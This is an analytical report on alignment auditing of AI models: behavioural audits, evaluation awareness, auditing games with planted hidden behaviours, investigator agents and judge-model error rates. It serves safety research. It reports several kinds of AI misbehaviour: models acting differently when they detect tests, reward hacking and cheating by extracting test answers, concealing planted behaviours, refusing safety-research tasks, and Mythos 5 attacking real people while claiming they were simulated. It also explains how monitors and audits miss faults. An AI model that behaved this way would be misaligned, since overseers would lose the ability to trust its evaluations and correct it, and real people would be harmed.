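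Anthropic's breadth-first agent, which holds many conversations in parallel, had a harder job because nobody told it what to look for. It uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to read the large number of possibly concerning transcripts it produced. The seven successes therefore depended on both the agent and its reader, and the time spent reading is part of the result. Ten behaviours are also very few. Even if they were a random sample of the faults that models have, finding seven would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Anthropic has since built AuditBench, which offers auditors 56 models with hidden behaviours.

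Another reason for caution about these figures is that the faulty models in Bloom's trial were instructed to display their behaviour, so nothing prompted them to hide it from a tester. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) likewise tested an audit on saboteur models that had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. Success in such trials is weak evidence that a tester would catch a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test.

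### What the latest system cards report

Anthropic's "automated behavioral audit" works on the same principle as Petri but is much larger. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 human-written scenarios. A judge scored each session on roughly 30 dimensions.

Anthropic uses the audit's results to compare each model with its predecessors. In July 2026, it described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on this audit, with better scores than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on several measures. One strength of the audit is that it can produce results unfavourable to the developer. In September, for example, Anthropic reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5.1.

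Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. They are the same underlying model, and Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. The card for these models includes a measure of evaluation awareness that doesn't depend on the target mentioning it. An investigator model with tools for reading the target's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the target internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collected the figures:

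| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

If the measure is sound, awareness of being tested affected what Mythos 5.2 did in more than two fifths of the audit. It may have made the model more careful, or more reckless because nothing seemed to be at stake. The card has little information about the direction or size of the effect, and cheema objects that readers can't tell how much to adjust their confidence in the other scores.

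Important safety claims depend on those scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses the alignment assessment to support the company's claim that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### What a clean result can mean

Leaving aside mistakes by the judge, an audit can miss a model's fault in three ways. It may not test the kind of situation in which the fault appears (a failure of coverage). It may test that situation without drawing out the behaviour (a failure of elicitation). Or the target may recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would.

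Let *c* be the chance that some test covers the situation, *e* the chance that a test which covers it would draw the behaviour out of an unsuspecting target, and *a* the chance that the target recognises the test and holds back. Then

chance that the fault appears in a transcript = *c* × *e* × (1 − *a*)

With *c* and *e* at 80% and *a* at 20%, this is 51%. If the judge catches 80% of the cases it is given, the figure falls to 41%. No one has measured all these quantities for a real audit, and they surely differ from one fault to another. But the calculation shows how several fairly good steps can combine into a mediocre search.

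### Situations that no test covers

Anthropic said its first 111 seeds were too few to explore many unusual cases. Version 2.0 added 70 more, including ones about AI agents colluding with each other and about a target that can call on another model with no safety training. Before that, a clean result on the standard set gave little information about either situation. A larger library helps, but people still have to think of the situations. Anthropic advises seed writers to brainstorm broadly and draw on real incidents, so some kinds of fault will enter the library only after they have caused trouble.

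Some situations are difficult to cover in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in the hacking exercise of July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise, and wrongly stated that they were simulated and part of the evaluation. Petri simulates every person the target deals with. A target that said the same thing there would be right and would harm no one, and the transcript would contain no error for a judge to find.

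This may not be an isolated mistake. Anthropic notes that Claude models often assume that a harmful situation is an evaluation when it isn't. Researchers usually worry that evaluation awareness will make a model look too good in tests, but a model that too readily assumes it is being tested may also behave worse in real use.

### Tests that fail to draw a behaviour out

In October 2026, Slater and colleagues reported the rise in a cheating score from 1.7 to 6.1 as part of a larger experiment. They used two models as auditors, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and two as targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. One behaviour they tested for was reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. The auditor had either no extra material, a real software project as inspiration, or transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark.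 The table shows the average reward-hacking score, on a scale from 1 to 10, over 18 to 20 conversations in each case.

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Real codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok testing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok testing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

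Grok 4.5 as a target could thus score 1.3 or 9.1, the difference between a model that almost never cheats and one that nearly always does. The auditor had received the abstract of the benchmark's research paper along with the transcripts, and most of the increase remained when the researchers supplied the abstract alone. The abstract probably gave the auditor a clearer idea of what to aim for. The increase disappeared when the researchers used another team's seeds for the same behaviour. For the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions, neither kind of material had a consistent effect.

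These results don't show which score is right. The highest score is the most informative about whether the target can be led to cheat at all, since a low one may only mean that the auditor's tests were unimaginative. But a high score may overstate how often the target cheats in ordinary work, because the auditor may have been very good at setting traps. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before choosing one, which seems like the minimum.

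An audit can also fail because the test never runs. In one of the researchers' conversations, the auditor wrote its tool calls as plain text, so nothing was tested, but the transcript still received the lowest possible score, which is the best result for the target. In the tests of harmful compliance, OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as auditor unless it had the codebase, and the researchers had to leave its results out of that analysis. An organisation that counts scores without checking that the tests ran could mistake either problem for good behaviour.

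The target can also cut a test short by refusing the task. Souly and colleagues used Petri to simulate an AI company, with the target as a research assistant, to test whether AI models would sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part, for instance when the research would make models less inclined to preserve themselves. Openly refusing a task isn't sabotage, but researchers can't learn from a refusal what the model would do if it accepted.

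The auditor caused some of the refusals. It had an instruction to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made a harmless task more provocative. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training models to solve pupils' homework instead of giving teaching advice, which targets sometimes refused. When the researchers removed the instruction for some of the tests, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the early Opus 4.5 refused slightly more.

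### Targets that recognise the test

Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The environment may seem fake, because the user doesn't write like a real one or a tool returns obviously fake data. The task itself may also raise suspicion, because few people ever ask a model to do anything so consequential. Testers can fix the environment but can do less about the task, since a test of sabotage needs something worth sabotaging. If a real task of that kind would raise the same suspicion, though, the test is still a fair guide to how the model would behave.

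Petri 2.0 tries to make its test environments more realistic in two ways. A realism classifier, which is another language model, checks each move by the auditor and sends implausible ones back for rewriting before the target sees them. The developers also rewrote the seeds by hand, adding names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent, and making opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. On Claude models, the median drop in evaluation awareness was 21.7% with the new seeds alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both. These are relative figures, so a model that showed awareness in 30% of transcripts would still show it in about 16% with both measures. They also cover only awareness that the target states. Anthropic expects unstated awareness to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much.

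The UK institute went further and imitated a particular product, Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. Souly and colleagues studied the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers, and copied its tools and its way of handling long conversations. They then took records of their co-workers' real work with Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and had the simulator play them out. Any difference between the real and simulated transcripts should therefore come from the environment. When shown one transcript of each kind, the best model tested correctly picked the evaluation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

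In the sabotage scenarios, the models could still tell the simulation from real work, and they often gave the high stakes as their reason. Without prompting, the early Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason before answering, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers can conclude very little from this because they couldn't see its reasoning.

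The study found no sabotage by any of the four models. A judge model flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Souly and colleagues call the result initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, and they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught. That seems about right, because the result is evidence that these models don't readily sabotage safety research, but much weaker evidence about a model that waits for a safe opportunity.

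Rolling back can hide the target's suspicion. If the auditor abandons every branch in which the target voices suspicion, the last branch will look free of it, although the target may only have stopped mentioning it. Souly and colleagues think this effect is minor with current models, because their auditors don't search very hard for such a branch.

Researchers can test more directly whether a model's recognition of being tested matters by interfering with it. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an experiment from Anthropic's card for that model. The researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated and repeated the behavioural audit. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, while results on other evaluations changed little. The ordinary audit therefore probably made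 Opus 4.6 look slightly safer than it was. Opus 4.6 is several generations old, so the result may not hold for Mythos 5.2.

Making a test more realistic can make its results harder to interpret. When Petri's developers made the opportunities for misbehaviour less conspicuous, several targets took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Transcripts showed that some targets had missed the opportunity among the everyday material around it, so the drop did not necessarily mean better behaviour. In the experiments by Slater and colleagues, using the real codebase lowered the reward-hacking scores that had room to fall. Much the same happened in three of four pairings with a library of codebases that Anthropic had assembled to make audits more realistic. Slater and colleagues suggest that the material may have made the auditor less inventive, or that targets may really cheat less when a task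 looks real. The more realistic test is worse at finding reward hacking if the first explanation is right, but more accurate if the second is.

The latest version of Petri has an add-on, Dish, that runs tests with the target's real system prompt and inside the real software the model is deployed in, rather than imitations of them. This should remove many of the clues in the environment that tell the model it is being tested, but high-stakes tasks will look as unusual as before.

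### Training against the test

A developer that has a cheap automated test for misbehaviour will be tempted to train the model until it passes. Anthropic's 2026 work on automated alignment research is close to this. Anthropic had Claude train other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, sycophancy and violation of privacy. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model, looked at the score and tried again. The measure of success was the share of the safety gap closed:

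gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60 to 90 out of 100 would have closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the kind of failure. On deception it averaged 85%, while six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing a score, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. The comparison therefore mainly shows how much repeated attempts help.

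Those repeated attempts also weaken the benchmark as evidence. A pass is informative to the extent that a sound model is more likely to pass than a faulty one. Suppose a sound model passes 95% of the time and a faulty one 30%. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is sound by about three. If the developer keeps training until the model passes, a model that still has the fault outside the test may pass 90% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.06. The model may well have improved, but passing this test is no longer useful evidence that it has.

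Anthropic dealt with the problem by holding back a group of benchmarks that Claude never saw during its work, and by also running Petri on the results. The best methods improved scores on these tests too, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that Claude had done more than fit the models to particular questions. The evidence depends on the tests staying hidden, and Anthropic had recently learned that Claude can cheat in such work by extracting test answers from a remote server. A monitor that read about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%).

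A withheld test also becomes less informative as developers reuse it. If a developer looks at the Petri scores, discards the methods that did badly and tries again, Petri has become part of the training loop, even if no model trained on its transcripts. Petri is less vulnerable to this than a fixed benchmark, because its auditor improvises a new conversation each time and there are no set answers to memorise. But its standard seeds are public, and simulated situations may have a recognisable style. Gupta and colleagues warn that evaluation awareness could get worse if transcripts from Bloom end up in training data. A model could then learn to behave well in the kind of scene that these tools write, which would raise its scores even if its behaviour elsewhere did not improve.

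In the last part of the study, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The method used just over 2,000 training examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. The normal procedure may be very wasteful, but it's also possible that much of what a model learns from it falls outside what these tests measure. Anthropic cautions that evaluations like Petri are "only proxies" for real-world misalignment.

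## Agents that search a model for hidden behaviour

A person starts a test in Petri or Bloom with an idea of what might go wrong, but an investigator agent is given only a model and has to work out whether anything is wrong with it, sometimes over hundreds of steps.

### The original auditing game

Researchers score investigator agents in auditing games, where they plant a fault in a model for the agent to find, because nobody can say how many faults an agent has missed in a real model. Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed the method in March 2025.

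The fault in their game concerned reward models. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a reply, and developers use its scores to train other models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team made the target from Claude Haiku 3.5. The team first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases common to all reward models. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it did.

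To win, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned about certain biases and is exploiting them. Chocolate in a savoury dish is only a symptom of this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded.

### How the investigator works

Anthropic gave its investigator agent three kinds of tool. The agent can use the chat tools to hold conversations with the target, change its system prompt, force the opening words of a reply, or have it continue a piece of text outside the chat format. It can use the data tools to search the target's training data for exact words or for passages with a similar meaning. The third kind lets it examine the target's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks these numbers into features, each of which tends to be active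 when the model is dealing with a particular topic. In one investigation Anthropic describes, the agent suspected from such features that the target recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning the target.

Anthropic also published the record of a winning run, which lasted 780 turns. By turn 30, the agent had concluded that the target had a commercial bias from its reward-model training. At turn 126, it searched the training data and found the fictional Oxford study, and it corrected its explanation within a few turns. It then continued for about 650 turns and ended with a much broader diagnosis: the target had learned from coordinated fabrications across nearly all areas of human knowledge.

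The final report lists 139 behaviours. The invented study had only 52, so well over half of the entries must be behaviours it didn't include. Some look like ordinary chatbot habits, such as giving several examples when one would be enough. The run counted as a success because the report identified the cause, but a developer who received it would have had to do a lot of sorting.

### Finding the answer and recognising it

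The investigator won the game in 13% of its runs. Anthropic found that it tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the company ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

Boyer (2025), in reading-group notes titled *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, says that the combining agent started from ten randomly chosen reports. The chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds is

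1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

The runs can reasonably be treated as independent, because each starts fresh on the same target and 13% is the success rate on that target. A combining agent that always recognised a correct report would therefore have won about 75% of the time. The actual agent won 42% of the time, which suggests that in at least a third of trials, at least one of the ten reports was correct but the agent did not choose it. If it sometimes won when all ten reports were wrong, it must have missed a correct report even more often.

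Running more investigator agents makes it more likely that one of them will find the hidden behaviour, but someone then has to pick out the correct report from several wrong ones. A real audit has no answer key to check the reports against.

These figures may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic developed and tested it on the same game. Boyer notes that each run took three to eight hours and that the agent often failed to page through long search results. On Anthropic's production models, the agent found harmful content but missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail and excessive initiative.

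### AuditBench

A game with one target can't show which kinds of fault an investigator tends to miss, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 targets. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

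The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. The model then behaved as the documents described.

The models trained on conversations confessed to their hidden behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. The researchers wanted targets that would hide their behaviour, so they trained the models not to confess, in one of two ways. The milder method used conversations with the confessions edited out. The stronger one, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to do, and it reduced confessions to about 1–2%. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting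 each one and two ways of concealing it, there were 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and it kept a research log and a list of suspected behaviours. Once it had written 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a judge model decided whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations, chat alone and chat plus one of 12 tools, and ran each one 16 times on every target, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

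This scoring is generous. A run counts as a success even if only one of its ten guesses is right, and the success rate doesn't show whether the agent could tell which one. Some of the other guesses may also be true, since the researchers did not remove the quirks that Llama already had. Every target also has a planted fault, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model. A smaller blind trial in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include two benign models.

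### Which tools helped

Three of the tools elicit text that the target might not produce in an ordinary conversation. *Prefilling* sets the opening words of the target's reply. *Persona sampling* makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own. *Text completion* gives the target raw text to continue. Each tool came in a plain version, in which the investigator wrote every prompt, and a scaffolded version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the replies together.

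| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain prefilling, persona sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of the 50 most worrying Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The scaffolded tools could uncover behaviours that the agent hardly ever found by chatting. When persona sampling had the model that favoured Anthropic write users' messages, the model wrote as people who said they worked there. The agent used this clue to decide what to try next, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

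Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents with milder concealment training, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with stronger concealment training. On this second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat.

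The 58.0% success rate for scaffolded text completion is an average of very unequal results. The tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. In text completion, a model continues a document, so the tool is particularly good at revealing what the model learned from documents. Much of its success may therefore be due to the researchers having planted the fault by training on documents.

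Tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger concealment training.

### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator agent, by checking whether the tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on these checks but didn't help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Part of the gap is hindsight, because one check used a judge that already knew the planted behaviour, and it is much easier to see that a clue fits a known answer than to work out the answer from the clue. The researchers give three further explanations, based on what the agents did.

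Agents often don't use their tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often chose opening words the target would probably have said anyway, which wasted the chance to elicit unusual responses. The scaffolded versions succeed largely because they don't leave these decisions to the agent.

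A noisy tool can also distract investigators from a method that was working. Those that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to follow up leads from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which were mostly irrelevant because Petri's standard seeds focus on sabotage. The summaries did help investigators find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which they found in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But they found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Steering a target towards honesty caused a similar problem, because the steered models gave answers describing faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued them.

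The third difficulty is turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by returning the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Another target became peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

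A more capable investigator might well overcome all three problems. Until someone shows this, an evaluator can't assume that an agent with a good tool will perform as well as the tool does on its own.

### Better tools and a stronger investigator

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models report their own faults. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained a small add-on, the adapter, that made each copy describe what it had learned. They then attached the adapter to models that weren't used to train it. The standard AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool in their comparison. But Sheshadri and colleagues now give 58.0% for their own best tool, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and the adapter's advantage may be small.

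The adapter produced a correct description at least occasionally for 50 of the 56 models, or 89%, so a gap between the tool's performance and the agent's remained. False reports are one likely reason. Shenoy and colleagues tried the adapter on two models that deliberately underperform, after ten detection methods had failed on them in an earlier auditing game. The adapter described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about these models, but also in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that had no such behaviour.

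With the adapter, an open copy of the target from the original auditing game revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it. Its answers never revealed that it was trying to please reward models, so an auditor who relied on them alone would have lost the game.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated the original target again with a stronger investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a new tool called a natural language autoencoder. The tool consists of two models trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, in the hope that they will describe what the activation represents.

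In some runs, the investigator had no access to the target's training data, which made its task harder in that respect than in 2025. In practice, the data responsible for a fault may be extremely rare, or no specific data may be responsible. In the runs without training data, the investigator identified the cause 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The tool's descriptions can be wrong, however. They sometimes mention phrases that are not in the text the model was reading, and a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch than a false quotation.

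More evidence did not always help. Agents did better when they could search only the documents from the first training stage, which included the invented Oxford study, than when they could search the data from every stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the agents strongly expected the fault to come from the later stages, and so mainly searched there when they could. This resembles the fixation on early hypotheses that Anthropic saw in 2025, except that these agents had their hypothesis before they started investigating.

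The researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the published auditing game. Newer models may have been trained on descriptions of the game, which would make them as unsuitable for it as a human auditor who has already played. Researchers will have to continue making new targets or keep some private.

Neither study isolates the effect of a stronger investigator. Shenoy and colleagues kept AuditBench's investigator and changed the tool, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different model, scaffold and grading rule from those used in 2025. Today's best models are considerably more capable than Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.6, so they would probably do better on the same targets.

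### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these figures is that a fault planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model further on that one subject. Julian Minder and colleagues found that this can leave clear traces in the model's activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that detects such traces by comparing the model's word predictions with those of the original model. The method turned up words about cakes from a model with false beliefs about baking, and "cat", "kitten" and "furry" from a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers. A fault that arises by itself may not come from such narrow training, so it may not leave these traces.

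Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. A "model organism" is a model with a deliberately planted behaviour. The researchers planted three harmless behaviours in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, and used seven training methods for each. One method, meant to be more realistic, mixed the relevant examples into the model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards. Because a stronger behaviour is easier to find however it was planted, they adjusted the training so that the different versions of a model showed the behaviour about equally often.

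Four techniques for reading activations then gave very different results depending on the training method. The realistic method often produced models that were harder to read, and models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's replies were usually harder still. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the techniques were tested without an agent to follow up clues. Even so, the results give good reason to doubt that a high success rate on conventionally planted faults will carry over to natural ones, at least for tools that read activations.

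An auditor's score also depends partly on how carefully someone built the target model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) shows that models can display a planted behaviour equally often while differing greatly in their general ability to hold a conversation. In its experiments with models biased by a patient's gender, age or race, a model's results on a broader set of quality checks correlated with whether an auditor found the bias.

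The researchers who run auditing games accept much of this. Anthropic said in 2025 that planted behaviours provide a known answer to score against, but acknowledged that they may be unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues varied their training methods for this reason. They say that nobody knows which method best imitates the difficulty of auditing future models, and that evaluators should therefore test their tools on many kinds of target.

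This argument supports using auditing games to find an agent's weaknesses, since an investigator that can't find a crude planted fault probably shouldn't be trusted to find a subtle natural one. It gives weaker support for treating the success rates as estimates of what an agent would catch in a real model. The rate can fall from 51.3% to 22.2% when researchers change how they train the target, and the origins of natural faults vary even more, so no single figure can represent them.

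Natural faults aren't always harder to find, though. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, while many models with natural faults would not be, and some natural faults are conspicuous. AuditBench accidentally included one when a mistake in the training data taught many of the models to write an imaginary reply from the user after finishing their own. A judge model found the fault while looking for unplanned behaviour in the investigators' transcripts, and a more specific check then found it in 20.3% of the transcripts sampled. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

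Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe another case, from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Researchers read its activations with the natural language autoencoder, and the results suggested that the model kept representing the user as someone whose first language was not English. This led them to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. People had noticed the problem before using the tool, and they ran the investigation themselves, so the case is better evidence for the tool than for an agent working alone.

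## Missed cases, false alarms and what they do to a result

The third premise is that people can measure both missed faults and false alarms, and allow for them. AuditBench measures how often an investigator agent misses a planted fault, but not how often it would report a fault in a model that has none. Transcript reading offers the best test of the premise, because researchers have given judge models both harmful and harmless transcripts with known labels.

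### Why most flags can be wrong

A check's detection rate is the share of real cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones. Together with the base rate, which is how common the behaviour is, they determine how far people can trust a flag:

share of flags that are correct = (misbehaving transcripts flagged) / (all transcripts flagged)

Statisticians call the detection rate "sensitivity" and the share of harmless cases that a check does not flag "specificity". Some researchers instead report the miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a test set of 3,010 labelled samples.

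Suppose a judge model reads 100,000 transcripts, of which 1% contain misbehaviour. It detects 98% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,930 | 94,070 | 100,000 |

Only 980 of the 5,930 flags are correct, or about 17%. The judge wrongly flags a small share of the harmless transcripts, but there are 99 harmless transcripts for every real case. The flags are still useful, since about one in six flagged transcripts is a real case, compared with one in 100 transcripts chosen at random. Among the transcripts that the judge did not flag, only about one in 4,700 is a real case.

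With detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is

share of flags that are correct = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The result depends heavily on the base rate. For the same judge:

| Base rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

The last row applies to behaviour as rare as the workarounds Anthropic found in under 0.01% of Mythos 5.1's monitored outputs. A judge with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 500 false alarms for each real case.

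A better detection rate would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. In the example, that share would still be 17% if the judge caught all 1,000 cases, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 50%. As a rough rule, half the flags from a sensitive check are correct when its false-positive rate is about equal to the base rate. The share can be much lower for less accurate checks. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) used the results of AI-assisted people who looked for deliberate sabotage in records of research to calculate that only about 1.6% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 1%.

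### Recovering the true frequency

A judge that is wrong about most of its flags can still give a good estimate of how common the behaviour is. The share of all transcripts that it flags, *r*, is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

*r* = *db* + *f*(1 − *b*)

Solving for the base rate gives

*b* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the example, *r* is 5.93%, so *b* = (0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.01. This is the correct 1%, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which flags were false.

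Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for judge models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it whenever a judge's verdicts go into a published figure. In practice, *d* and *f* are estimates from a calibration set, a group of cases that people have labelled.

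The correction works badly for a weak judge. If the judge flags 60% of real cases and 40% of harmless ones, the correction divides by 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of five points in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases and that its margin of error can grow sharply.

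A judge that misses most cases can make faults look rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked AI agents handling customers' transactions and caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of fault. If such a judge flags one conversation in ten, the true rate may be between 29% and 56%, though this range is only an illustration because the study didn't measure the judge's false-positive rate. In one case the judge flagged nothing, which left no flag rate to correct. The study concludes that a flag rate near zero from such a judge is almost no evidence of how common the faults are.

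Even a good judge needs a large calibration set when the behaviour is rare. An evaluator using the judge in the example to estimate a 1% base rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would need more than 8,000 labelled harmless transcripts to measure the false-positive rate alone. The evaluator could get the same precision without a judge by reading about 1,500 randomly chosen transcripts. The judge saves labour only if its false-positive rate is much lower, or if evaluators can use one calibration set for many studies.

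### Error rates measured on other data

Using one calibration set for many studies assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in all of them. Suppose an evaluator measured the judge's rates as 98% and 5%, then used them to correct results from a new set of transcripts. In every row below, the true base rate is 1%, but the judge's actual error rates on the new transcripts vary.

| Detection rate on new data | False-positive rate on new data | Share flagged | Estimated base rate |
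|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5% | 5.93% | 1.00% |
| 72% | 5% | 5.67% | 0.72% |
| 98% | 6% | 6.92% | 2.06% |
| 98% | 4% | 4.94% | −0.06% |

A fall of 26 percentage points in the detection rate makes the estimate about a quarter too low, but a change of one point in the false-positive rate either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero.

Changes of this size are likely. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined public datasets on reward hacking and gave six language models the same instructions for detecting it. On two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and their detection rates were 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. These two datasets contain long records of agents using tools, which most assurance agents have to read. The datasets also differ in subject, labelling and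 the types of cheating they include, so the results don't show which difference caused the drop.

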